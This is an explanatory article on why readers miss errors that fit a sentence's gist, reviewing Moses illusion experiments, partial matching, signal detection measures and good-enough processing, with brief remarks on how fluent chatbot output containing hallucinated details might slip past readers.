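# Why readers miss errors in fluent text: semantic illusions, shallow processing and language model output

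## What is a semantic illusion, and how is a missed error measured?

A semantic illusion is a failure to notice a wrong word or detail because it fits the general sense of the sentence. The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two". Most people who give this answer know that Noah takes the animals aboard in the biblical story, and they say Noah when asked afterwards who sailed the Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and many use that name for all such errors.

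To make such an item, an experimenter replaces one correct term in a question with a false one. This produces a distorted question, and the false term is called the impostor. A close impostor shares much of its meaning with the term it replaces, while a distant one shares little. For example, *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) notes that Moses and Noah are both men, leaders and biblical characters. In its question about who found the glass slipper left at the ball, Snow White is the close impostor for Cinderella and Pocahontas the distant one. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis on the illusion, also includes items built around nouns, verbs and adjectives rather than names, such as a statement that fermented pear juice is called cider.

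### The experiments of 1981

The Ark question was a playground trick long before Erickson and Mattson studied it in *From words to meaning* (1981), which reports three experiments. In the first, participants read questions one at a time on a computer screen, for five seconds each. Four of the questions were distorted. Although Erickson and Mattson had warned participants that some questions might be faulty and have no answer, participants gave the ordinary answer (such as "two" to the Ark question) to 52.3% of the distorted questions.

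The mean covers only four questions and doesn't show how they differed. An article on the website Brewminate reports that 80% of participants who later named Noah correctly had missed the error in the Ark question, and that participants had seen an example of a faulty question before they began. Büttner, who tabulated the semantic illusion experiments published from 1981 to 2001, gives only the mean, so the 80% figure rests on the popular article. Both figures can be right: if 80% of people missed the error in the Ark question, an average of about 43% missed the errors in the other three. In that case the Ark question, the most famous of the four, is unusually effective, and 52.3% is the safer figure to quote for the effect in general.

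In their second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked participants to mark each one true or false. They suspected that a question draws attention to finding the answer and away from the name. The illusion rate fell to 26.5%, but it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the change of task, because a printed booklet also replaced the timed screen. The third experiment went back to questions but kept the booklet, and Büttner lists its rate for the basic items as 35.8%, still well below the original 52.3%. Questions do seem to cause more illusions than statements, since Büttner found this when presenting the same content in both forms.

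The third experiment also varied the impostor, so participants might read Moses, Adam, Abraham or Nixon in place of Noah. Published summaries disagree about the result. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) gives 52.3% for all the impostors related to the correct term. Büttner gives 35.8% for the basic impostors, 33.2% for those chosen for similar meaning and 13.5% for those chosen for similar sound. Her figures deserve more trust because they separate the kinds of impostor, and because 52.3% is exactly the result of the first experiment and looks like a copying error. She also reports rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 53% for the four sound-alike items, so nearly all of the 13.5% comes from a single question.

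The illusion disappeared when Nixon's name replaced Noah's in the question, and nobody disputes this result. People who object to Nixon have evidently read the name and remembered that they may object to a question, so skipping the word or forgetting the instructions can't easily explain why they accept Moses.

### Separating a missed error from ignorance

Someone who answers "two" because they believe that Moses sailed the Ark has a false belief and has not overlooked an error. Büttner therefore defines an illusion as occurring only if the person demonstrably knows the correct fact. Experimenters usually establish this with a knowledge check, a direct question later in the session, such as "Who took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" They then discard the trials on which a participant fails the check.

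Participants often don't know the fact that a question gets wrong, even when it was chosen as common knowledge. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) used such questions, but its participants, mostly undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, answered only about 76% of the check questions correctly in one experiment and about 80% in another. Between a fifth and a quarter of the items therefore couldn't be used to measure whether participants noticed errors. Excluding such trials may not change the illusion rate much, though. When Speckmann and Unkelbach did so, the rate went from 54% to 52%.

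The check can underestimate what participants knew, because they take it when tired and after reading the distorted questions, which can damage the knowledge it is meant to reveal. Beucler and colleagues cite *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) as evidence that earlier exposure to the errors lowers scores on the later questions. Suppose a participant arrives knowing about Noah, reads the Moses question without noticing the error, and later types "Moses" in reply to the check. The experimenter will attribute the miss to ignorance and discard the trial, although it was a real illusion. Some people will also fail the check because they would recognise Noah's name but cannot recall it on demand. Beucler and colleagues instead selected questions that most people in an earlier sample could answer, and confirmed that their own participants did well on the undistorted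 versions (92% correct in their first experiment). This is good evidence that the group knew the answers, but it does not show whether a particular participant knew a particular answer.

The distinction between ignorance and oversight applies equally outside the laboratory. When a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, one reader may accept it because they don't know when the treaty was signed. A reliable source would help that reader. Another reader may overlook the error despite knowing the correct year, which is all they need to catch it.

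### Hits, false alarms and what they leave out

The illusion rate covers only distorted questions, so a participant who called every question faulty would have a rate of zero without distinguishing faulty questions from sound ones. To detect this, experimenters mix in sound questions and count hits, which are real errors that the participant flags, and false alarms, which are correct details that the participant flags. H is the proportion of distorted items flagged, and F is the proportion of sound items flagged.

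Kamas and colleagues were the first to analyse the Moses illusion in this way, and one of their experiments shows what the illusion rate can conceal. One group answered the questions aloud and said "can't say" to any that seemed distorted. A second group only pressed a button marked "distorted" or "normal". The button group caught 62% of the distorted questions and the answering group 40%, but the button group also flagged 11% of the sound questions, against 5%. Not having to answer made readers readier to call a question distorted, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the measure of discrimination that Kamas and colleagues used. The illusion rates were almost identical (38% for the button group and 37% for the answering group), largely because only the answering group could say "don't know".

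Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and hearing, gives a way to pull these apart. Imagine that every sentence gives the reader some feeling that something is off. Distorted sentences give more of it on average than sound ones, but both kinds vary, and the two ranges overlap. The reader flags a sentence when the feeling passes some threshold. Two numbers then describe the reader:

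d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The first number, d′, is sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong details from right ones. It equals the distance between the average feeling from a distorted sentence and the average feeling from a sound one. At zero the reader cannot tell them apart at all. The second, c, is response bias, the general readiness to call something wrong. Zero means a neutral threshold, a positive value means reluctance to flag, and a negative value means eagerness. (Kamas and colleagues computed A′ and B″D, which serve the same two purposes without assuming normal curves.)

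Published group means are enough for a rough calculation. In the first experiment of Speckmann and Unkelbach, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and could choose "can't say" for any that had no answer. On average they chose it for 7.88 of the 20 distorted questions and for 2.12 of the 20 sound ones. So:

H = 7.88 / 20 ≈ 0.39, and z(H) ≈ −0.27

F = 2.12 / 20 ≈ 0.11, and z(F) ≈ −1.25

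d′ ≈ −0.27 − (−1.25) = 0.98

c ≈ −½ [−0.27 + (−1.25)] = 0.76

The H of 0.39 means that the students flagged about four in ten distorted questions, and the F of 0.11 means that they also flagged about one in nine sound ones. The d′ of 0.98 puts the two kinds of question roughly one standard deviation apart, so the students could tell them apart, but with a large overlap. The c of 0.76 means that they leaned strongly towards accepting questions. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would catch about 69% of the distorted questions instead of 39%, but would also flag about 31% of the sound ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common errors are. In a text with one false detail among a hundred true ones, a reader with the neutral threshold would have a 69% chance of catching the error but would raise about thirty false alarms.

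These values are approximate, partly because z is not linear. When people differ in their bias, applying the formula to the group's average answers usually gives a lower d′ than computing d′ for each student and then averaging. These students differed a great deal, with a standard deviation of 4.74 out of 20 for flags on distorted questions. Some of them must also have missed errors through ignorance, since this experiment had no knowledge check, and some probably used "can't say" to mean "I don't know". When Speckmann and Unkelbach later reworded the option as "This question can't be answered in this form", with a different sample, flags on sound questions fell to about one in forty.

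Even with perfect data, c measures only where a reader's threshold for reporting an error lies, not why it lies there. A positive c is equally compatible with a reader who has doubts but doesn't report them and one to whom the impostor looks right.

### From trivia questions to generated text

Researchers use several overlapping terms for how readers miss errors. One is knowledge neglect, the failure to use a fact one remembers when reading something that contradicts it. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) gives an example that uses a statement instead of a question. Readers often miss the error in a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, but later show that they know it is the Pacific. The term does not imply a particular cause.

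Good-enough processing is the broader idea that people interpret a sentence only in as much detail as the task seems to need. In the version that Beucler and colleagues describe, a quick, rough analysis runs alongside a slower, more exact one and often finishes first. The quick analysis is usually adequate, but not when the question is distorted.

Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading or understanding something, and disfluency is felt difficulty. Even the typeface can make a text feel easier to read. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed questions in an easy or a difficult font. People caught more distortions in the difficult font but gave fewer correct answers to an undistorted question.

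This work bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compose text by predicting likely next words. They write fluently but sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present a false or unsupported detail as fact. Such a detail could often serve as a close impostor, because a model that predicts likely words will tend to produce a wrong name or date of the right general kind. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that the fluent and authoritative tone of generated text may invite trust or shallow processing, but calls this effect speculative and asks for studies to test it.

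The laboratory findings may not all carry over to long, fluent, generated text that people read for information. Participants in a Moses experiment read one sentence at a time, usually know that some are faulty, and in many designs meet a fault in every second item. A person reading a chatbot's answer has several paragraphs to get through, perhaps a small disclaimer at the foot of the screen, and no idea how many errors to expect. These differences should make errors in the chatbot's answer easier to miss. However, people often consult a chatbot because they do not know the answer, and an error they miss for lack of that knowledge is not a semantic illusion.

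## Why does a wrong word that fits the gist get through?

To answer the Ark question, a reader has to take in the words, recall the Ark story and compare the two. The error could get through at any of these steps. The reader might not take in the name Moses, or might take it in but fail to recall Noah. They might notice the mistake and silently correct it, answering the question the experimenter evidently meant to ask. Or they might compare the question with the story too loosely to notice the difference.

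Reder and Kusbit tried to distinguish between these explanations in the five experiments of *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991). They gave participants distorted questions with one of two instructions. In the literal task, participants had to answer "can't say" to any distorted question. In the gist task, they had to overlook the distortion and answer as if the question were undistorted, so "two" was the correct answer to the Moses question.

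### Ruling out the simpler explanations

Erickson and Mattson had already made participants read the questions aloud, so that they took in at least the sound of the wrong name, and the illusion still occurred. But people can read a name aloud without thinking about who it refers to, so Reder and Kusbit looked for a finer measure. In their fourth experiment, participants pressed a key to bring up each word, and the computer recorded how long they spent on it. According to Kamas and colleagues' summary, participants spent if anything longer on the name when they missed the error than when they caught it, whereas they should have spent less time on it if they missed the error because they skimmed the name. The fifth experiment is less clear, because Büttner describes the trend for its best-prepared readers first in one direction and then in the other. Reading time is also only a rough measure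 of how deeply someone has thought about a word, but neither result supports the idea that readers skip the name.

Reder and Kusbit tested whether people miss the wrong word because they fail to retrieve the right fact. Before the questions, participants studied sentences such as "Clark Kent becomes Superman when he changes in a phone booth". Later they might read a question about Clark Kent changing in a toll booth. Studying the facts made people faster and more accurate in general, but it reduced the illusion only slightly. In Büttner's table, the pooled illusion rate for the second and third experiments is 35% without study and 31% with it, and there is a similar drop in the fifth experiment, from 29% to 24%.

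The same table shows a much larger rise in correct responses to distorted questions in the literal task, from about 46% to 64% if one averages the second and third experiments. Most of this gain came from people who would otherwise have said "don't know" or given some other wrong answer. Such responses fell from roughly 19% to 5%, while illusions fell by only four points. So retrieval may contribute a little, but nearly a third of the errors got past people who had read the correct version shortly before. (Reder and Cleeremans, in *The role of partial matches in comprehension* (1990), report a drop from 40% to 34%. This is probably not independent support, since their rates of correct response match those of Reder and Kusbit's third experiment to the nearest whole number.)

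If readers noticed the error and silently corrected it, they should find the literal task, where they report the error, easier than the gist task, where they ignore it. Instead, participants were faster and more accurate in the gist task. In the fourth experiment, they responded correctly to 76% of distorted questions in the gist task and 57% in the literal task. This rules out the idea that most people see the mistake and politely keep quiet. Readers might still correct the error too quickly to be aware of doing so, but that would be hard to distinguish from a loose comparison with memory.

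Reder and Kusbit settled on the loose comparison, which they called partial matching, because they had ruled out the other explanations they considered. But they may not have considered every plausible explanation. More direct evidence comes from studies that varied how well the wrong word fits.

### How partial matching works on the Ark question

In partial matching, the reader accepts a sentence because enough of it, though not all, agrees with memory. Kamas and colleagues describe this as activation spreading through a network of linked concepts.

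1. The words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" activate the Ark story in memory.
2. "Moses" activates the story too, because Moses has many links to it. He is a biblical character, an old man with a beard, and someone people associate with a story about water.
3. The combined activation passes the level at which the reader accepts the story as the one the question is about.
4. The reader takes the answer, "two", from the story. At no point have they compared Moses with Noah.

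Nixon has no such links. Kamas and colleagues also assume that total activation is limited, so an unrelated name uses up activation that could have gone to the Ark story.

A small formula shows how this works. Let *w* be the share of the total activation that goes to the name, and let *s* be the proportion of the name's share that reaches the Ark story. If the rest of the question sends everything to the story, the match is:

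match = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *s*

Kamas and colleagues use one-sixth as an example of the share that goes to Moses. The other values here are invented for illustration. Noah has an *s* of 1 and a match of 1, Moses has an *s* of 0.75 and a match of 0.96, and Nixon has an *s* of 0 and a match of 0.83. A reader who accepts any match above 0.90 will accept Moses and object to Nixon.

The formula also implies that errors are harder to catch when a question contains more words that fit, because the wrong name then gets a smaller share of the activation. If Moses gets only a tenth, the match rises to nearly 0.98. Reder and Kusbit's first experiment supports this. In the literal task, people responded correctly to 62% of the distorted questions with few related terms and 42% of those with many, while the number of terms made no difference in the gist task. However, Büttner's table lists an illusion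 rate for only some of these participants, and it is 33% for both kinds of question, which leaves some doubt about the effect.

Loose matching is useful outside trick questions because people rarely meet a fact in exactly the words in which they learned it. If remembering required an exact match, it would fail most of the time. Kamas and colleagues mention S., a professional mnemonist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. S. remembered things exactly as he had met them, and he had trouble recognising faces and voices because they kept changing.

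### A quick check and a slow one

Park and Reder (2004) developed this into a two-stage account. As Beucler and colleagues describe it, an automatic process first checks whether the sentence roughly matches memory. If the match is close enough, the reader moves on. Only a poor match leads to a slower, more effortful analysis, which can establish that the name is wrong.

A threshold therefore determines whether the reader inspects a word, and it produces both the speed and the errors. Suppose that the fit of correct words varies around some average, and that close impostors fit 1.5 standard deviations less well. (These numbers are also invented.) A reader who inspects only words that fall two standard deviations below the average correct word will stop at about 2% of correct words and 31% of close impostors, and will miss the other 69% of impostors. In a text of 500 words, the reader will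 make about 11 unnecessary inspections. If each takes half a second, they add six seconds to a reading time of around two minutes.

A more careful reader might inspect every word more than one standard deviation below the average. This reader lets through only 31% of close impostors but also stops at 16% of the correct words, which adds about 79 unnecessary inspections, or 40 seconds. If the text contains one error or none, the faster reader's trade-off is sensible. Either reader's quick check would catch a distant impostor, say one five standard deviations below the average.

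### What makes an impostor easier to accept

If readers judge a word by how well it fits the gist, they should miss more errors when the wrong word is close in meaning to the right one. Van Oostendorp and de Mul tested this in *Moses beats Adam* (1990), in which Dutch participants judged statements true or false. They accepted 29% of the false statements with a closely related name and 16% of those with a less related one. When they did catch the error, they took longer if the name was closely related.

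Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) found that the effect of similarity depends on the task. When people had to detect errors, they responded correctly to 39% of questions with a similar impostor and 59% of those with a dissimilar one. When they could ignore errors and just answer the question, a similar impostor made them faster, as one would expect if the same overlap that hides the error also helps the reader find the answer.

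A real similarity in meaning isn't even necessary. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) had participants learn arbitrary word pairs before they judged the statements. Some pairs linked a word from a later statement with its impostor, as if someone had memorised "Ark – Moses". These were the illusion rates:

| | No pair learned | Pair learned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less related name | 17% | 32% |
| Closely related name | 30% | 44% |

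Learning a meaningless pair had about as large an effect as choosing a name with a related meaning, and the two effects added together. The learning strengthened the connection between two words without making the statements more plausible, yet participants accepted more false statements. This is the best evidence here that readers respond to the strength of a connection without checking what the connection is.

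The evidence that readers miss a wrong word because it sounds like the right one is weaker. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked for the famous line that Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question, although they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. In the first experiment, participants caught 91% of unrelated wrong names, 77% of those that sounded like the correct name and 67% of those related in meaning. Büttner objects that "Armstrong" is the right surname for the first man on the moon, so the question tests more than sound. Both men are also famous Americans. Her objection is strong because Erickson and Mattson's sound-alike names caused almost no illusions, apart from one item.

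A similar sound does seem to make a wrong name harder to notice when the meaning is also close. Shafto and MacKay used a question about the 1868 impeachment trial of Andrew Johnson, who became president after his predecessor was assassinated. Theodore Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson also became president this way, but only Lyndon Johnson has the right surname. In the second experiment, participants caught 70% of wrong names that resembled the right one only in meaning, but 51% of those that also sounded like it. Shafto and MacKay didn't check participants' knowledge in either experiment, so these figures include some errors that people missed through ignorance.

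People also differ in how well they catch errors. Hannon and Daneman (2001) suspected that this involved two separate abilities, one for using knowledge from long-term memory and one for holding and processing information in working memory. To measure the first, they gave participants short passages about real and made-up animals, such as a "mirt" that resembles an ostrich but is larger. Participants then judged statements, some of which required them to combine or compare what they already knew about real birds. To measure the second, participants read sets of sentences aloud, judged whether each sentence was acceptable, and then recalled the last word of each one.

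The distorted questions varied in how close the impostor was to the correct term and in how strongly the rest of the sentence pointed to that term. With a strong context, participants caught 53% of close impostors and 64% of more distant ones. With a weak context, they caught 56% and 68%. Knowledge access was the better predictor of success when a close impostor appeared in a weak context, and working memory was the better predictor when the context was strong. Hannon and Daneman concluded that two mechanisms contribute to the illusion. The statistical model with separate contributions fit their data best, but context changed the detection rate by only three or four percentage points. That is a small effect to support a second mechanism, and the evidence that closeness matters is much stronger.

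### Better detection or more suspicion?

Kamas and colleagues tried four ways of helping people catch more errors and tested whether each one improved sensitivity or only shifted response bias. Their conclusion is in their subtitle, "Response bias not sensitivity".

In the first experiment, participants studied the correct facts before answering questions. The facts had either the critical name in capitals ("NOAH took two animals ..."), the answer in capitals ("Noah took TWO animals ...") or no capitals. The second experiment, as described earlier, compared people who only judged the questions with people who also answered them. In experiments 3A and 3B, the capitals appeared in the questions, such as one about how many animals "MOSES" took on the Ark. Experiment 3B added a knowledge check.

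The fourth experiment varied which aspect of the name's meaning participants had just considered. Before the Ark question, they answered a question about something that sets Moses apart from Noah ("What sea did Moses part?"), something the two share ("What religions study the story of Moses?") or something irrelevant. When the Ark question contained no error, the distinguishing question was about Noah instead.

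The table compares two conditions, one meant to help and one not. A′ is a measure of sensitivity on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Comparison | Distorted questions caught | Sound questions flagged | A′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: name or answer in capitals during study | 75% vs 63% | 4% vs 3% | 0.896 vs 0.865 |
| 2: judging only or also answering | 62% vs 40% | 11% vs 5% | 0.827 vs 0.792 |
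| 3A: name in capitals in the question or no capitals | 62% vs 48% | 9% vs 4% | 0.831 vs 0.791 |
| 3B: as 3A, with a knowledge check | 66% vs 53% | 6% vs 4% | 0.864 vs 0.831 |
| 4: distinguishing or irrelevant question beforehand | 59% vs 47% | 3% vs 4% | 0.836 vs 0.792 |

People caught more errors in every row. In the first two experiments, the difference in A′, a measure of how well people told distorted questions from normal ones, was not statistically reliable. It was reliable in Experiments 3A and 3B, but participants also became more willing to flag any question that contained capitals. Even with the wrong name in capitals, they answered about a quarter of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. Only the distinguishing question in the fourth experiment made people more sensitive to errors without a reliable change in bias.

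The formula for the match suggests why. Capitals give more weight to the whole name, including what Moses shares with Noah. If Moses's share of activation rises from one-sixth to one-quarter, the match falls only from 0.96 to 0.94. A question about parting the sea draws attention to a difference between the two men. If this reduces *s* from 0.75 to 0.50, the match falls to 0.92 even though Moses's share stays at one-sixth. Kamas and colleagues concluded that readers match features of a concept rather than whole words.

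Their subtitle is somewhat stronger than their results. The gain in A′ is between 0.03 and 0.05 in every row, so the experiments differ more in statistical reliability than in the size of the gain. The first experiment had usable data from only 27 people, and its shift in bias was not reliable at the usual 5% level either. Kamas and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 500 participants to confirm the small differences that missed significance, and they argue that such differences would mean little anyway. The other common measure, d′, supports their interpretation better. It changed little and in no consistent direction in experiments 2, 3A and 3B, and its rise of about half a unit in experiment 4 just missed significance. Overall, drawing attention to a word seems mostly to make people more suspicious of it, and may make them slightly better at judging it.

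Tests of any remedy for missed errors should also measure how often readers doubt correct text. Suppose a program highlights the names in a text and readers then catch more false ones. If nobody has counted how many correct names they also doubted, the improvement could be due entirely to readers becoming more suspicious of all names. The early studies of sentence focus are open to this objection because they had no correct versions of the critical sentences for comparison. Extra suspicion can still be worth having, but only if errors are common enough, or checks quick enough, to make up for the false alarms.

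The one manipulation that clearly improved sensitivity is hard to use in practice, because the experimenters had to know that the right name was Noah to write the helpful question about Moses. Someone who already knew about such an error in a text could simply correct it.

### What partial matching doesn't explain

The most obvious gap is the threshold. If a reader accepts Moses, we can say that the overlap was above the threshold, and if they object, that it was below. Without an independent measure of overlap, this only restates the result. Van Oostendorp and de Mul's similarity ratings partly fill the gap, since they predict which errors people will catch, but they do not predict how much similarity a particular reader will accept on a particular occasion.

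Reder and Cleeremans had a related difficulty when they proposed a neural network to model the illusion. A network trained on correct statements can complete a partial pattern, and because the patterns for Moses and Noah overlap, it can still produce "two" when the input contains Moses. This models the gist task well, but the network has no obvious way to perform the literal task. A poor match produces a weak or garbled output, which doesn't show whether the question is faulty or the answer is missing from memory. People can usually distinguish the two, responding "can't say" to a faulty question and "don't know" when they lack the answer.

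Kamas and colleagues' results also raise a problem for the slow second stage. In their second experiment, people who only had to judge the questions took longer and flagged twice as many of the sound ones. A stricter threshold would send more words to the second stage. If that stage worked well, it would catch the errors and clear the correct words, so readers would flag more distorted questions without flagging more sound ones. Either the second stage is itself a rough match, or people sometimes object without using it.

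The timing of responses is also hard to reconcile with the idea that catching an error requires an extra stage, since catching one should then take longer than missing one. Van Oostendorp and de Mul found that people rejected false statements faster than they accepted them. Beucler and colleagues tested the idea more directly by having participants give a first answer under time pressure while doing a memory task, then letting them reconsider. Some people avoided the illusion even in the hurried first answer. Those who fell for it were already less confident than when they answered the undistorted questions. So a mismatch can lower a reader's confidence without stopping them from answering "two", which a threshold that sorts words only into accepted and suspect can't explain.

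## How much of a sentence do readers work out?

In partial matching, a sentence is almost a list of words, each of which activates something in memory. This may explain why readers accept Moses in place of Noah, but not how fully they work out who did what to whom. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) addressed that question with the theory of good-enough processing, which holds that readers do not always form a full and accurate analysis of a sentence, although most researchers had assumed they did. In *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, Ferreira and Patson (2007) point out that a listener usually needs only to reply sensibly or nod at the right moment, and rarely has to prove they understood every detail.

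### Misreading sentences that contain no error

Much of the evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation that a later word rules out. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", most readers first take the baby to be the one Anna dressed. Then they reach "spit up", which needs a subject, and the baby is the only candidate. That leaves "dressed" without an object, so it can only mean that Anna dressed herself.

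Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested whether readers finish this repair. Students read sentences like this one at their own pace and then answered a question such as "Did Anna dress the baby?" The correct answer is no, but 65.6% of answers were yes. When the sentence began with the baby and ended with "while Anna dressed", 12.5% were yes. In a second group, adding a comma after "dressed", without changing any words, reduced yes answers from 57.3% to 11.5%. Each group had only 16 students, but the differences are very large.

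The verb matters here. If a man was hunting and a deer ran into the woods, readers can reasonably guess that he was hunting the deer, whatever the grammar. With verbs like "hunt", readers gave wrong answers 49% of the time even when the order of the clauses prevented the false start. Readers can't make this guess from "dressed" without an object, so the errors about Anna must come mostly from the false start.

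Readers seem to correct only part of their misreading. Another experiment used a sentence in which a steak fell to the floor while Harry chewed. After the garden-path version, only 12% of answers to "Did the steak fall to the floor?" were wrong, compared with 62% for "Did Harry chew the steak?" Readers understood that the steak fell but often still thought Harry had chewed it. A general tendency to say yes would produce some of this gap, since yes was correct for the first question and wrong for the second. That tendency can't explain the effect of the comma, because the correct answer in that comparison was always no.

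Readers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with average ratings around 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also more likely to abandon a misreading when it made little sense. In one experiment, readers wrongly answered that Bill hunted the deer 36% of the time when the sentence said it ran into the woods, but only 21% of the time when it paced in the zoo.

Chromý's (2022) results in Czech complicate this account. After garden-path sentences, people made more errors about the initial misreading, as expected, but also about readings that the sentence had never permitted. Some of the mistakes may therefore reflect general confusion after a hard sentence. The question "Did Anna dress the baby?" might also put the wrong idea back into the reader's head. Ferreira and Patson answer this concern with a study in which participants were asked only to recall the sentences,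 and most still recalled the mistaken version.

### Who caught whom?

Garden-path sentences are unusual, but Ferreira (2003) found that people sometimes misunderstand ordinary passive sentences too. When students heard sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and had to name the one who performed the action, many chose the dog.

Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test with 24 of her sentences and 72 usable participants. The question after each sentence took a bare form such as "Catcher = fish?", and participants pressed yes or no. These are the correct answers about who performed the action:

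| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active | 99.5% (The angler caught the fish) | 91% (The fish caught the angler) |
| Passive | 90% (The fish was caught by the angler) | 74% (The angler was caught by the fish) |

The 26% of wrong answers to implausible passives reflects confusion and other mistakes as well as misreading. With two buttons, a confused participant who guesses will be wrong half the time, and participants also got 12% of the filler questions wrong. Implausibility lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points for passives and about 8 for actives, but the difference between those drops was not statistically reliable. The replication therefore gives good evidence that passive form and implausibility each cause errors, but weaker evidence for Ferreira's finding that the two together are especially harmful.

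Ferreira proposed that listeners use two shortcuts alongside a proper grammatical analysis. They take the first noun to be the doer, and they prefer the meaning that fits what they know about the world. Both shortcuts give the wrong answer for "The dog was bitten by the man". Listeners had no trouble with "It was the man who bit the dog", a rare construction that keeps the doer first, so unfamiliar grammar alone doesn't explain the errors. Most answers in the table are correct, so the shortcuts don't usually override the grammatical analysis.

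Bader and Meng (2018) raised a more serious objection. They gave German speakers similar sentences and asked whether each one was plausible and who did what. People who judged plausibility correctly still made mistakes about the roles. But to know that a roast ruining a chef is implausible, they must have understood which one did the ruining. Bader and Meng concluded that listeners had analysed the sentence properly and then lost track of the roles when they tried to retrieve them for the second question, which would mean that some of what looks like shallow processing is forgetting.

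### How well the theory has held up

The theory makes three main claims: readers leave ambiguities unresolved, they use shortcuts in place of a full analysis, and they process a sentence deeply only when the task requires it. A review of the 531 works that had cited the 2002 paper by November 2022 included only 21 that tested any of these claims directly on healthy adults. Most of the others mentioned the theory in passing or used it to explain a surprising result after the fact. The reviewer judged the evidence mixed, with the strongest support for unresolved ambiguity and for the effect of the task.

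Swets and colleagues (2008) had people read sentences about, for example, "the maid of the princess who scratched herself in public", where either woman could have done the scratching. Participants who expected superficial questions read these ambiguous sentences faster than clear ones, which suggests they left the ambiguity open, since trying to resolve it should have taken longer. Participants who expected questions about the scratching showed no such advantage. Logačev and Vasishth (2016) fitted computational models to the same data and concluded that readers rarely, if ever, leave an ambiguity open in this way.

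Gilbert and colleagues (2021) found that the task had a similar effect on how readers interpret single words. Their participants read that an old man headed for the bank but had a long way to swim. Readers first think of the usual meaning of "bank" and have to revise it at the end of the sentence. If they do revise it, they should later be more likely to think of rivers when they come across "bank" alone. This happened reliably only when the task had required them to think about the meaning of the sentence, and reading for general comprehension was not enough.

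The evidence on shortcuts is the least clear. There is good evidence that readers habitually take the first noun as the doer, but researchers have not agreed on what else counts as a shortcut. The reviewer also found that the theory is loose enough for opposite results to seem to support it. For example, a slow response to a difficult phrase may show that the reader analysed it fully, while a wrong answer about the same phrase may show that they didn't. Good-enough processing is therefore more useful for describing what readers often leave undone than for predicting which error a particular reader will miss.

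### Where should they bury the survivors?

Unlike the sentences so far, the question Barton and Sanford (1993) asked contains a false detail, which brings it closer to the Moses illusion. After a story about an air crash, they asked readers where the authorities should bury the survivors. Many people suggest a place. Ignorance can't explain this, because the mistake contradicts only the meaning of a common word, not a fact of history or scripture, so checking readers' knowledge would be pointless.

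How many people noticed the problem with burying survivors depended on how well the words fit the scenario. Survivors and burials both belong in a story about an air crash. People don't expect deaths in a bicycle crash, so the mention of burial is odd in itself and more readers catch the problem. This suggests that readers check whether a word fits the situation before they work out how it combines with the words around it. Good-enough processing and partial matching explain this in much the same way. In both accounts, the reader accepts "survivors" because it generally fits the situation, and doesn't consider whether survivors would be buried.

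Sturt and colleagues (2004) found that readers may also remember only the rough meaning of a word. Participants read a short text twice and tried to spot a word that had changed between readings. If Jamie liked "the cider" in the first version, they were more likely to miss a change to "the beer" than to "the music", especially when the wording drew no attention to what he liked. Many apparently remembered only that Jamie liked some kind of drink.

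In the Moses illusion, the correct fact is in long-term memory, and readers may have learned it years ago. Cook (2000), in *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension*, tested what happens when the correct term is in the text itself. Her passages introduced something and later referred back to it by the wrong name. For example, a story might introduce a cello and then mention "the violin". Reading times showed that participants missed the error more often when the two things had many features in common, even when the passage had dwelt on their differences or the sentence structure had drawn attention to the earlier term. General knowledge of the two things seemed to influence readers more than their memory of the passage did.

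Cook's experiments suggest that readers are poor at noticing when a text contradicts itself if the two conflicting details are similar, even though both are on the page. This matters for longer documents, including answers from a language model. However, she used passages written for the experiments and did not test generated text.

### Does the reader's brain register a missed error?

A reader who doesn't report an error may still have reacted to it. Electrodes on the scalp can detect these reactions within a second of a word. One such reaction, the N400, is a negative wave about 400 milliseconds after the word, and it is usually larger when the word fits its context badly. Another, the P600, is a positive wave that comes a little later and often accompanies an attempt to reanalyse the sentence.

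Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2005) played Dutch listeners stories in which an object took the place of a person. In one, a tourist argues about his heavy suitcase at an airport desk, and the woman behind the desk speaks to the suitcase. A mistake this obvious should produce a large N400, but it produced only a positive wave from about 500 to 600 milliseconds, with no N400. Nieuwland and Van Berkum concluded that listeners had briefly accepted the suitcase because it was prominent in the story, and had noticed the mistake a moment later. Some semantic illusions may therefore last only a fraction of a second.

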